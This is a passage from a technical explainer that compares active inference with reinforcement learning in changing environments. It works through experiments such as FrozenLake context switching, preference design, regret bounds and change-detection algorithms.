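As κ grows, the reward term outweighs the entropy. In the limit, the plan with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open.

For a given problem, a finite κ is enough. With 9 states and 4 steps, the entropy cannot exceed 4 × ln 9 = 8.8 nats, so a κ of 88 ranks any two plans correctly if their expected rewards differ by more than 0.1. If κ were set to infinity from the start, every plan with any chance of missing the best state would score infinitely badly, and the agent could not rank those plans.

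The best fixed plan is not always the best behaviour, because it cannot react to what the agent finds on the way, as in the T-maze. Da Costa and colleagues proved that standard active inference, which adds up the scores of fixed sequences of actions, is certain to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. They also proved that sophisticated inference, which plans how to react, does so over any finite number of steps, and that in the limit it becomes the same backward calculation that dynamic programming uses. Both results extend to hidden states if the agent's inference is exact. The published version of sophisticated inference usually approximates, so how close it comes to maximising reward depends on how good its beliefs are.

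The theorem's conditions cover some changing environments. The slot-machine game meets them if the player knows the payout rates and the chance of a swap, since the game is then a fixed POMDP. It no longer meets them once the casino sets both machines to 5%, because the player's model is then wrong. Where the theorem holds, active inference matches reward maximisation, but information for its own sake counts only as a tie-breaker, so most of what distinguishes active inference is lost.

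### Control as inference

Some RL researchers had already described optimal action as a problem of probabilistic inference. In this approach, called control as inference, the modeller keeps the reward and invents an extra yes-or-no variable for each step, which records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward and is never above zero. The agent assumes that the answer was "yes" at every step and infers which actions probably led to that. For a single choice between actions that were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

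P(a | yes) = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(a′))

With rewards of ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, the agent chooses the first action 80% of the time, as the active inference agent did with a precision of 1.

Over many steps, this method usually maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions, so it is also called maximum-entropy RL. Its best-known algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic. Da Costa and colleagues note that it learns continuous control tasks from less data than versions that maximise reward alone. Because the goal includes randomness in the agent's actions, the agent does not need a separate rule for exploration.

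Da Costa and colleagues consider control as inference the RL approach closest to active inference. Loosely, control as inference minimises risk, while active inference minimises both risk and ambiguity. If the agent observes the state exactly, there is no ambiguity and the two nearly coincide. They differ when some places give clearer observations than others, because only the active inference agent will give up some reward to move to a place where it can observe more clearly.

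### Who supplies the preferences?

Sajid and colleagues count it as an advantage that active inference does not rely on an explicit reward signal. An agent can indeed prefer a place, a temperature or a sound without such a signal. But it still needs a distribution over these outcomes, which someone has to specify or the agent has to acquire.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that specifying an agent's prior preferences amounts to reward design. They tested four ways of specifying them in a 3 × 3 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, four moves away, without knowing beforehand what its actions did. It compared all 256 sequences of four moves, of which six reach the goal.

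"Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" preferences spread it out, with more on squares nearer the goal. Either kind can stay the same throughout an episode, or the designer can "shape" it by specifying a path of target squares, one for each time step. The RL equivalents are a reward only at the goal (sparse), a reward that rises on the way there (dense) and extra rewards for intermediate steps (reward shaping).

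Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes. With hard, shaped preferences, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped preferences, the agents took longer to learn and some still failed occasionally later. Without shaping, the success rate collapsed at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most later episodes. Soft preferences did slightly better than hard ones here, with agents at the goal on 15% of all time steps compared with 14.2%. Perfect agents would have been there on 20%.

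Torresan and colleagues trace the unshaped agents' mistakes to the way risk treats uncertainty. Suppose a hard preference puts 92% on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares. A plan that certainly ends on a wrong square has a risk of −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats. A plan that the agent has hardly tried might end anywhere, and if the agent predicts all nine squares equally, the risk is only 1.9 nats. The unfamiliar plan looks much better, although the agent gives it only a one-in-nine chance of reaching the goal. Risk therefore leads the agent to try plans it knows little about, in addition to the novelty term that is meant to do this. This helps the agent learn but also draws it away from plans that work.

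The shaped agents settled on one route and learned little about the rest of the grid, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this.

### Preferences learned from experience

An agent can also learn its preferences. One simple method is to count how often each observation occurs and prefer the more frequent ones. Suppose an agent starts with one count each for "goal" and "hole", and so prefers them equally. If it falls into the hole first, the counts are 1 and 2, and it prefers the hole by ln 2 = 0.69 nats. This makes another fall more likely. After ten falls without reaching the goal, the counts are 1 and 11, and the preference has grown to 2.4 nats.

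Sajid and colleagues defend this kind of learning by arguing that outcomes an agent can reach are ones it can live with. They also acknowledge that the agent may settle into a niche that looks reward-minimising from an RL point of view. The method does not distinguish frequent good outcomes from frequent bad ones. If conditions slowly get worse, the agent's preferences shift to match them, and it will not try to restore the earlier conditions.

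It is much safer for an agent to learn where to find rewards than to learn which observations to prefer. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent with a fixed preference for rewarding observations that learns which hidden states produce them. The agent keeps a count for each pairing of state and observation. At the end of an episode, it adds each observation to the counts, dividing it among the possible states according to how likely it believes each one was at the time. The counts also reflect how uncertain the agent is, since two wins out of two are weaker evidence than 200 out of 200.

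This method fails if the agent is wrong about the hidden state. A slot-machine player who believes that A is the good machine, when it is actually B, will attribute wins and losses to the wrong state, which makes the next inference worse. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to jumping to conclusions.

### The dark room

A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. Animals do not do this, so it seems minimising surprise cannot be what drives them.

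Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. An agent that expects regular meals, warmth and company would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. Moreno-Bote (2026) describes the principle in this way, treating events as surprising when they threaten the agent's ability to stay near a set of desired observations. He also argues that agents can stay near these observations better by directly maximising their probability than by minimising free energy, which only bounds that probability.

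This reply relies on the agent's preferences. An agent that expects darkness will stay in the dark, and an agent that learned its preferences in a dark room would expect darkness. Torresan and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from minimising free energy alone. To explain why an animal leaves the room, the principle needs a separate explanation, such as evolution, for why the animal expects food.

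Another reply is that an agent planning by expected free energy acts to resolve uncertainty. Sajid and colleagues contrast a well-lit place, where sights are informative, with a dark one, where they are not. Suppose that a room can be in four equally likely states, each of which looks different in the light, that all of them look black in the dark, and that the agent has no preference among the five possible sights. The expected free energy is ln 5 = 1.61 for staying in the dark and ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22 for switching on the light. The agent minimizes this quantity, so it switches on the light, and the difference of 1.39 is exactly the information it gains.

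Once the agent has seen the room, though, this reason disappears. If nothing in the room changes, light and dark both score 1.61 from then on. Curiosity keeps the agent out of the dark permanently only if the room keeps changing, so that the agent's knowledge goes out of date. Otherwise the agent needs preferences to keep it out of the dark.

The dark-room problem also arises in RL. An agent whose reward function only penalizes loud noises will sit somewhere quiet, and its designer has to change the rewards to fix this.

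### Goals that depend on the agent's own state

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Similarly, Sajid and colleagues ask whether an agent controlling a thermostat should be rewarded only for turning on the heating in winter. In active inference, the agent can prefer a certain temperature or energy level and work out when heating or eating will help. An RL agent can do the same if its state includes the temperature or energy level and its reward depends on it. The reward rule is then fixed, even though different actions are rewarded at different times.

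Sometimes the goal itself changes, as when the delivery driver's employer starts caring about fuel instead of speed. An active inference agent needs new preferences but can keep its map, and a model-based RL agent can also keep its map when it receives a new reward function. A model-free agent has to relearn, because each of its stored values depends on both the environment and the old goal.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues go further and abandon goals altogether. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that animals try to keep as many future paths of actions and states open as they can. Under this principle, food matters only because an animal that runs out of energy can no longer act.

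*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared the two approaches in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. The agent could store up to 30 units of energy, used one per step, gained 15 from a full source, and died at zero. In the main version, a full source stayed full with probability 0.8 at each step, and an empty one refilled with probability 0.2. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. Beliefs were updated in the same way under both approaches, so any difference between them came from their objectives.

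The occupancy agent maximised the discounted entropy of its own actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could choose freely among the five actions forever would collect ln 5 / 0.01 = 161 nats. A dead agent has only one action left and collects nothing. The occupancy agent therefore avoided starving although its objective had no explicit penalty for it. The active inference agent had equal preferences for every combination of position and energy, except for a strong preference against having no energy.

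With a high precision, the active inference agent settled at one food source. At β = 10 it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and survived for 4,883 steps on average. At β = 0.5 it roamed over nearly the whole grid but survived for only 539 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then compared the occupancy agent with an active inference agent at β = 0.8, which lived about as long and chose its actions about as randomly:

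| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Both agents acted more randomly when they were well fed and headed for food when energy ran low. The occupancy agent used its spare energy to travel, regardless of what it might find. The active inference agent instead had a reason to stay on a food source, because standing there shows whether the source is full, which lowers the ambiguity by ln 2 = 0.69 nats on every step.

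Counting information gain directly would not make the agent travel either, because in this grid it learns more by staying at one source. A source it has just checked has a 20% chance of changing by the next step, so checking it again yields 0.50 nats per step. Visiting the other source yields at most 0.69 nats, after seven steps that yield nothing.

The comparison also depended on the penalty for being dead, which the researchers set by hand. Each step of life adds to an active inference agent's expected free energy, so the penalty must be large enough to make dying worse than living. With no penalty, agents with β below about 2.5 rated near-starvation above being full. The agent's preferences assign a probability of one in a million to having no energy, which implies a penalty of 1,382. With that penalty, the agent lived much longer but kept to a small part of the grid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote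 used 100, which let the agent both survive and explore but implies a preferred probability of 0.37 for death. At high precision, the size of the penalty made little difference.

The occupancy agent needed no such number, which is an advantage for a designer who doesn't know what the agent should prefer. Its trips between the sources are only weak evidence that it adapts better. Both sources kept refilling, so an agent never needed the second one, and the active inference agents with the highest precision outlived the occupancy agent. If one source had dried up for good, an agent that had kept visiting both would have known where else to go, but the experiment did not test this.

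## Inferring that the environment has changed

An agent with fixed goals still has to notice when the way to reach them changes. When an outcome contradicts its model, the agent can revise its estimate of a rule it takes to be permanent, which usually requires many outcomes. Or it can infer that a different rule, already in its model, now applies. Sajid and colleagues present this second, faster response as one of active inference's main attractions in a changing environment. It relies on a generative model with a hidden context that determines which rule applies. One surprising outcome can reverse the agent's belief about the context, without any relearning.

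### Counting outcomes and switching contexts

Suppose a frisbee lies at position 6 or position 8 on a frozen lake, and there is a hole in the ice at the other position. A counting agent assumes that the frisbee appears at position 6 with some fixed probability, and estimates that probability from experience. It represents its uncertainty about the probability with a Beta distribution, which has two counts, a for position 6 and b for position 8. Its estimate is a / (a + b).

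The agent's counts of frisbees and holes found at position 6 both start at 1. After it has found the frisbee there twenty times, the counts are 21 and 1, and the estimated probability of finding the frisbee there is 0.95. Then someone swaps the frisbee and the hole. The agent's next trip to position 6 ends in the hole, so the counts become 21 and 2. The estimate is still 0.91, so the agent heads for position 6 again. The estimate falls to one half only after 20 trips have ended in the hole.

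A context-tracking agent has two complete descriptions of the lake, "frisbee at 6" and "frisbee at 8", and a belief about which one is in force. Suppose it is practically certain that the frisbee is at 6, that its model allows a 1% chance of a swap between episodes, and that its observations are right 99.9% of the time. Before the next trip, the odds that a swap has happened are 1 to 99. Falling into a hole at position 6 is 0.999 / 0.001 = 999 times as probable after a swap as without one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio:

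odds of a swap = (1 / 99) × 999 ≈ 10.1

The probability of a swap is now about 91%, so the agent goes to position 8 next time. Both descriptions of the lake remain unchanged, and if the frisbee returns to position 6, one more fall will reverse the belief.

The agent is this fast because its model includes both a context variable and a 1% chance of a swap. That chance limits the odds in favour of "frisbee at 6" to at most 99 to 1 at the start of each episode, however long the frisbee has stayed there. If the model allowed no swaps, twenty successes at position 6 would multiply those odds by 999 twenty times. It would then take 20 contrary outcomes to bring the odds back to even, as many as the counting agent needs.

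The speed also depends on how clearly an outcome distinguishes the contexts. In the slot-machine game, where the good machine pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, a loss on machine A is only four times as likely after a swap as before. With a 1% chance of a swap on each pull, a player who starts out certain that A is the good machine needs four losses in a row before B becomes the better bet.

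Modellers often set the chance of a switch by hand. In *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference*, Mancinelli, Torzoni and colleagues (2026) simulated competing firms that infer from noisy stock signals whether to keep up production or reduce it. They set the chance of a switch between these two contexts to one half at every step and describe this as a neutral belief. But it means the agent begins each step at even odds whatever came before, so it keeps no memory of the context. A slot-machine player with the same setting would be 80% sure of A after any win on A and 80% sure of B after any loss on A, and would therefore change machines after every loss.

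The assumed probability of change does not have to be exact, however. Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, simulated a metal frame that adjusts its own stiffness to reduce vibration. The load on the frame switched between three patterns with a probability of 1 in 50 at each step, but the probability in the agent's model was 1 in 10. The agent still learned to stiffen the columns against horizontal loads and the beam against vertical ones.

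### The FrozenLake experiment

Sajid and colleagues compared context inference with RL on FrozenLake. The lake is a 3 × 3 grid, numbered row by row, and the agent starts at position 1, three moves from both position 6 and position 8. An episode ends when the agent reaches the frisbee or the hole, or after 15 moves. The agent scores 100 for reaching the frisbee and 0 otherwise, so its average score is the percentage of episodes in which it reached the frisbee.

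The researchers ran each agent 200 times, for 500 episodes each time. In the fixed version, the frisbee was always at position 6. In the switching version, it started there and swapped places with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

Two agents used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5. One moved at random 10% of the time, and the other started with entirely random moves and reduced their share to zero. A Bayesian RL agent kept Beta counts, drew 50 possible environments from them, solved each one, and averaged the resulting action values. The active inference agent had a log preference of 4 nats for the frisbee and −4 for the hole. A second active inference agent had no preferences.

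| Agent | Fixed lake | Switching lake |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian RL | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves fading out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

On the fixed lake, active inference and Bayesian RL both learned the task in fewer than ten episodes. On the switching lake, only the active inference agent with preferences did well. The 95% confidence intervals of the three RL agents overlap, so their ranking is unreliable. Their scores are also less impressive than they look, because an agent that always walked to position 8, where the frisbee was in 260 of the 500 episodes, would have scored 52.

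At the first swap, the success rate of every agent that had been seeking the frisbee fell to zero. The active inference agent recovered after one episode, both then and after each later swap. The RL agents took about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap. On later swaps, Q-learning with 10% random moves adapted fairly quickly because it had to correct only the values of the relevant actions, but the Bayesian RL agent needed longer each time.

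The active inference agent scores almost exactly what a perfect context tracker would. A perfect tracker loses half an episode on average at the start, because it cannot know where the frisbee is, and one episode at each of the five swaps, because it cannot foresee them. Losing 5.5 of 500 episodes gives a score of 98.90.

Sajid and colleagues attribute the Bayesian RL agent's slow recovery to its accumulated counts. The simple counting agent from the earlier example shows the effect if it goes through the same schedule:

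| Swap at episode | Counts for 6 and 8 just before | Contrary outcomes needed | Episodes until the next swap or the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 and 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 121 | 21 and 101 | 80 | 20 |
| 141 | 41 and 101 | 0 | 110 |
| 251 | 41 and 211 | 170 | 200 |
| 451 | 241 and 211 | 30 | 50 |

This agent would not detect the second swap, because the frisbee moves back before the counts even out. After the fourth swap, it would spend 170 episodes walking into the hole. Overall it would score about 52, no better than an agent that always went to position 8. The Bayesian RL agent in the study was more elaborate and scored 12 points higher, but old evidence limited it in the same way.

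### Changing and removing the rewards

In the runs with varied rewards, which the previous section described, 100 agents of each kind played 100 episodes on the fixed lake. Here the Q-learning agent made no random moves during evaluation. The table gives average scores, with the average number of moves per episode in brackets:

| Rewards | Q-learning | Bayesian RL | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
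| None | 0 (15) | 39.94 (9.17) | 44.00 (8.67) |
| −100 for the hole only | 0 (15) | 0 (15) | 0 (15) |
| +100 for the frisbee, four variants | 95.3–96.5 (3.4–3.6) | 99.7–99.9 (3.0) | 99.5–99.6 (3.0–3.1) |

The four variants in the last row differ in whether the hole carried a penalty of 100 and whether each ordinary square cost 10.

Without any rewards, the Q-learning agent had nothing to learn from and walked in a circle until time ran out. The other two kept moving and often reached the frisbee by accident. The active inference agent without preferences scored about 50 in the main experiment because finding the frisbee and falling into the hole are equally informative. Both reveal where everything is, and the agent had no other reason to choose between them. On a fixed lake it soon has nothing left to find out, and Sajid and colleagues note that its behaviour then loses its purpose.

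When the only reward was a penalty for the hole, all three agents avoided both positions and so never found out which one was safe. Curiosity did not help the active inference agent. The researchers translated a reward of −100 into a log preference of −ln 5, or −1.61. With even odds on the hole, visiting either position therefore carried an average penalty of 0.80 nats, which outweighed the information gain of at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Such an agent could not detect a swap either, since it would never visit the positions that had changed.

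In further runs without preferences, the active inference agent had to learn what it would observe at each position. It explored efficiently, crossing the lake without visiting any position twice and then taking new routes in later episodes. When it also learned to prefer familiar observations, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

### What the active inference agent knew in advance

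The active inference agent's model had 18 hidden states, covering nine positions in each of two contexts. In one context the frisbee was at position 8 and the hole at 6, and in the other they were swapped. The agent did not know at first which context it was in, but it never had to learn what the two contexts were. The Bayesian RL agent also knew that 6 and 8 were the only candidate positions, but it had no context variable, so it pooled old and new evidence about the frisbee in the same counts.

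The two agents therefore differed both in what they optimised and in what they assumed about the lake, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Separating them would take two more agents, a Bayesian RL agent with a context variable and an active inference agent without one. Sajid and colleagues ran neither, but we can estimate arithmetically how these agents would have performed.

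Bayes' rule gives the same belief about the context however the agent uses it. A Bayesian RL agent with the same two contexts and the assumptions in the example above would therefore also be about 91% sure of a swap after one fall. Since it gets a reward for the frisbee, it would go to the more likely position next. It would lose the same 5.5 episodes and score about 98.9.

Without a context variable, the active inference agent would have to change its estimates of what each position produces. These estimates had prior counts of 100, so the agent would have needed at least 100 falls to bring the estimate for position 6 down to one half. It would have adapted even more slowly than the Bayesian RL agent.

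The information-seeking part of expected free energy did not contribute much either. Positions 6 and 8 are equally informative, so information gain cannot favour one over the other, and the agent's preferences decide where it goes. The results show that representing a change as a switch between known contexts helps, and either framework can do this.

Sajid and colleagues largely concede this. They describe the simulations as an illustration of the concepts, and acknowledge that their comparison covers only standard, or "naive", forms of RL. They write that with additional design choices, such as explicit beliefs about hidden contexts, the Bayesian RL agent "may exhibit similar behavioral performance to the active inference agent". They leave open how active inference compares with more complex RL agents. Run and Ding survey some such agents that infer changed rules from recent experience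 without updating their parameters.

### When each outcome reveals little

FrozenLake makes context inference easy because a single visit reveals the context. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) studied a harder case, in which an agent chose between two slot machines under two contexts. In the volatile context, the better machine paid 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and the machines swapped every 10 trials. In the stable context, they paid 90% and 10% of the time and never swapped. The context changed every 40 trials. The agent could also use a trial to ask for a hint about which machine was better, and the hint was right 85% of the time.

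The agent knew both contexts and had to infer from its wins and losses which one it was in. A loss on the better machine was three times as probable in the volatile context as in the stable one, while a win was only 1.29 times as probable in the stable context. From even odds, one win would raise the agent's belief in the stable context to only 0.56, so its belief shifted over several trials after each change of context.

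The agent sometimes remained unsure which context it was in. In ten simulations of 200 trials each, all in the volatile context, its belief in that context stayed at about 0.58. Poschl attributes this to the noise in the rewards. The model also left out an obvious clue, which was how often the machines swapped. It assigned them the same 5% chance of swapping on every trial in both contexts, although they actually swapped once every 10 trials in one context and never in the other. The agent could therefore tell the contexts apart only by their payouts.

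A vague belief can still improve behaviour. Poschl gave the agent a "value profile" for each context, consisting of preferences, action biases and a precision, and the agent blended the profiles in proportion to its beliefs. The volatile profile had a strong bias towards asking for hints. The fitted agent asked for a hint on about 64% of trials in the volatile context and about 25% in the stable one. Poschl wrote both profiles by hand, so the agent did not learn this strategy.

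The study compared versions of active inference by how well they predicted simulated choices, and did not measure whether context inference earned more reward than RL. Poschl also lists untested cases, including contexts that switch at random times, rewards that drift gradually, and an unknown number of contexts.

### Contexts missing from the model

Suppose the frisbee on the lake moves to position 7, in the bottom left corner, and there are now holes at both 6 and 8. The context-tracking agent goes to position 6, falls in, and concludes that the frisbee must be at 8. It goes there, falls in again, and concludes that the frisbee is back at 6. If it always walks through position 5, in the middle of the grid, it will alternate between the two holes indefinitely, confident of the wrong answer after each fall. A Q-learning agent that sometimes moves at random would eventually find the frisbee.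 The active inference agent can't adapt here because it assumes the frisbee is always at 6 or 8, which is the same assumption that made it so fast.

The agent's surprise is evidence that something is wrong. It is about 0.01 nats per episode when the model is correct and nothing has changed, but averages roughly 3 nats per episode while the agent alternates between the holes. A single large surprise could mean that the context has switched, but surprises that continue after every switch suggest that the right context is missing from the model.

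Surprise can also prompt an agent to stop relying on habit and plan afresh. In Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, the motivating example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights stopped working, several Waymo robotaxis halted in the middle of intersections, and the company suspended its service. The researchers propose that a vehicle should normally follow its trained policy, and that surprise should make it plan with its world model. The new policy then moves from the trained one towards the planned one. The fraction of the gap that it closes is

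θ = 1 − exp(−ΩS)

where S is the surprise and Ω is a constant. With Ω = 1, a surprise of 0.1 closes about 10% of the gap, and a surprise of 3 closes 95%. In a slower second stage, the agent adds what happened to the counts in its world model. In a simulated driving task, Hashash and colleagues report that this agent handled unforeseen situations better than Q-learning and Bayesian RL, and improved the efficiency of inference by more than 36%.

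Replanning works if the world model still correctly predicts what each action will do. A broken traffic light does not change how brakes work, so a car can plan a safe way through the junction even though its usual policy no longer applies. If the predictions are wrong, a plan based on them will be wrong too. The agent must then wait for the counts to change, and if it has a long history, they will change slowly, as they did for the counting agent on the lake.

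Another approach is to give the model spare contexts. Torzoni and colleagues tested this on a simulated beam whose supports switched between three arrangements. The agent's goal was to bend the beam as much as possible by moving a weight to any of ten positions along it. The agent had three noisy sensors and five context slots. At first, none of the slots helped predict what the agent would observe. The researchers added small random differences between the slots, because identical slots would have received the same updates and stayed identical.

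As the agent gained experience, some slots came to represent the recurring arrangements, while the others stayed close to their starting values. With five slots, it identified the supports and bent the beam about as well as with three. Because each arrangement has its own slot, learning about one does not overwrite what the agent knows about the others. However, all three arrangements were present from the start, so the experiment did not test whether a spare slot could represent an arrangement that first appeared much later. Torzoni and colleagues compared their agent only with versions of itself that lacked some component, and left a numerical comparison with RL to future work.

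An agent can also create a new context when it needs one. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rodent task in which an animal collects rewards by visiting four places, A, B, C and D, in a repeating order. The places change between blocks of trials, but the order doesn't. The agent learns the order as an abstract "schema", along with a mapping from the four letters to places in the maze. When the places change, it has to learn only a new mapping. The schema the agent learned in one block carried over to the other 39.

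One version of the agent stores several mappings and keeps a belief about which one applies. If the average log probability of its observations under these mappings falls below −5, a probability of about 0.7%, it adds a new one. With 40 different blocks, this agent did about as well as one that relearned a single mapping each time. When the researchers drew the 40 blocks at random from a set of 20, so that some repeated, the agent with stored mappings learned faster because it could reuse them.

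This test was easier than detecting an unannounced change. At the start of every block, Van de Maele and colleagues reset the agent's belief about which mapping applied, so it did not have to overcome confidence in an old mapping. If the threshold is too easy to cross, a run of bad luck will lead the agent to infer contexts that don't exist, and if it is too hard, the agent will apply old mappings to new situations.

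An agent can't handle some changes by adding a mapping, because they alter the schema itself. If the rewards required a fifth place, E, the agent could keep creating mappings for A, B, C and D without finding one that worked. Van de Maele and colleagues suggest letting the agent create new schemas the same way it creates mappings, but they have not built this yet. According to de Vries, researchers are also trying to use expected free energy to choose between model structures, so that an agent would seek out observations that show which structure is right.

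## How reinforcement learning copes with change

The RL agents that did badly on the switching lake used few of the methods that researchers have developed for changing environments. The simplest methods make an agent forget old evidence. More elaborate ones detect a change and restart learning, or use recent experience to work out which conditions now apply.

### Forgetting old evidence

An agent that averages all its past outcomes adapts more and more slowly, because the thousandth outcome counts for only a thousandth of the average. A constant learning rate α prevents this by giving an outcome from k steps ago a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ, so older outcomes count for less.

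Suppose a slot-machine player has settled on machine A, which pays 80% of the time, and keeps playing it after the machines swap. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the average estimate for A takes seven pulls to fall to 0.5 or below. With α = 0.5, it takes one. But the higher learning rate also makes the estimate fluctuate more when nothing has changed, with a typical error of 0.23 rather than 0.09.

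A sliding window has the same trade-off but a sharper cutoff, since it counts the last W outcomes equally and ignores the rest. With a window of 10 pulls, the typical error is 0.13 and the estimate reaches the halfway point five pulls after a swap. With a window of 100, the error falls to 0.04, but reaching the halfway point takes 50 pulls. Discounting old evidence by a fixed factor at each step has almost the same effect as a constant learning rate.

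The designer has to choose the learning rate or window in advance, and the best choice depends on how often the environment changes. Forgetting old data also does little to help with options that the agent has stopped trying. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that algorithms built for a fixed world do badly when the environment changes because they learn to avoid the worse options, so they are slow to detect when one of them becomes the best.

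### How much loss is unavoidable

Dynamic regret measures how much reward an agent loses by failing to keep up. It compares the agent in each episode t with the policy that is best in that episode:

dynamic regret = Σₜ (V*ₜ − Vₜ)

V*ₜ is the expected return of the best policy, and Vₜ is that of the agent's policy. Suppose a player pulls machine A 1,000 times and the machines swap halfway through. Over the last 500 pulls, the player earns on average 0.6 less per pull than the best policy would, a dynamic regret of 300. Compared with playing the best single machine throughout, the player has lost nothing, since each machine pays out 500 times on average over the 1,000 pulls.

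In a fixed environment, the regret of a good algorithm grows with the square root of the number of episodes, because the algorithm makes fewer mistakes as it learns. Suppose N changes divide T episodes into about N equal stretches, and the agent starts learning from scratch in each. Its regret is about √(T/N) per stretch, so the total is about N√(T/N) = √(NT). Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) proved in *DARLING* that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the unavoidable regret is of the order of √(SAH³NT). Ignoring the other factors, regret over a million episodes is about 1,000 with one change and 10,000 with 100 changes.

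Researchers measure gradual drift with a variation budget V, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the total change in rewards and transitions from episode to episode. Over T episodes, an agent that learns from only the last W loses about T/√W from having too little data and up to about VW from using outdated data. The sum of these losses is smallest when W is about (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a total loss, or regret, of about V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Eight times as much change therefore doubles the regret. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) proves that if V grows in proportion to T, so must the regret, so the agent's average loss per episode does not shrink to zero.

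The best window depends on V, which an agent rarely knows. For the simpler problem of tracking the best point of a changing function, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) achieves the same rate without knowing V. The RL algorithm in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) restarts Q-learning at intervals. If it has to find a good interval without knowing V, its regret grows with T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, those terms are about 32,000 and 10,000. Ignoring change altogether is worse. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) notes that an unaware learner can keep losing reward at a constant rate even when the total change is small, because an error at one step carries through the whole episode.

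The lower bounds also hold for active inference agents, but they assume that the agent, unlike the context tracker, does not know both arrangements of the lake in advance.

### Detecting a change and starting again

Some algorithms learn as if the world were fixed, but run a statistical test for change and start again when it detects one. They need no advance estimate of how much the world changes. If machine A normally pays 80% of the time and then pays twice or less in ten pulls, luck is a poor explanation, because it would produce so few wins in only about one in 13,000 sets of ten. A test that treated five wins or fewer as a change would react sooner, but would give a false alarm in about 3% of sets.

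A detector can only pick up changes in what the agent observes. If B improves to 95% while A stays at 80%, a player who has settled on A won't see the change. Gerogiannis and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called DARLING, which runs probing episodes at regular intervals. In these episodes it takes random actions and uses the results only to look for changes, comparing old and new rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step. In a grid with nine squares, four moves and 15 steps, this means monitoring 540 streams of rewards and 4,860 streams of transitions. If any of them shifts, the agent discards everything it has learned and starts again.

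DARLING's regret matches the lower bound for problems with a finite number of states, provided that changes are far enough apart and probing reaches the places where they occur. In simulations it also outperformed rival algorithms, even when the environment drifted gradually. An earlier algorithm, MASTER, raised an alarm only when the agent performed worse than theory allows in an unchanging environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that this test could not raise an alarm before about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, or more than 400,000 years at a million episodes per second. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee.

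A restart is wasteful if most of what the agent knew is still true or will become true again. For example, a delivery driver who finds one road closed can still use what they know about the rest of the city.

### Inferring the task from recent experience

An RL agent can also use a latent-context model. The agent stores values or a policy for each context and infers which context now applies, as the context tracker did on the frozen lake.

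Meta-RL reduces the need to write contexts by hand by training a neural network on many related tasks, so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. In an early method called RL², a recurrent network takes in recent states, actions and rewards, and its internal memory comes to reflect the kind of task it is in. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new task only through changes in this memory.

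PEARL infers the task explicitly. An encoder network turns recent experience into a probability distribution over a variable z, which stands for the task. The agent then draws one value of z and acts as if it were correct. This is a weakness in problems like the T-maze, where the agent goes to whichever side it has drawn as the location of the food. It has no reason to read the cue, because it acts as if it already knew where the food was.

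*VariBAD* (2019) avoids this by giving the policy the whole distribution over z. An agent that knows left and right are equally likely can learn that reading the cue is worthwhile. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as combining the memory of RL² with PEARL's explicit uncertainty. A decoder network also receives the distribution and learns to predict transitions and rewards from it, so the encoder has to capture what distinguishes one task from another.

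Such agents can adapt in a few steps if the new task resembles the ones in training. Training only on tasks with the frisbee at position 6 or 8 doesn't teach a network that the frisbee could be at position 7. If every training task stayed fixed, the network also doesn't learn that a task can change halfway through. It may then respond to a change as slowly as the context tracker whose model allowed no swaps. Designers can train on tasks that switch, but they have to guess what kinds of switch will occur.

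### Beliefs as part of the state

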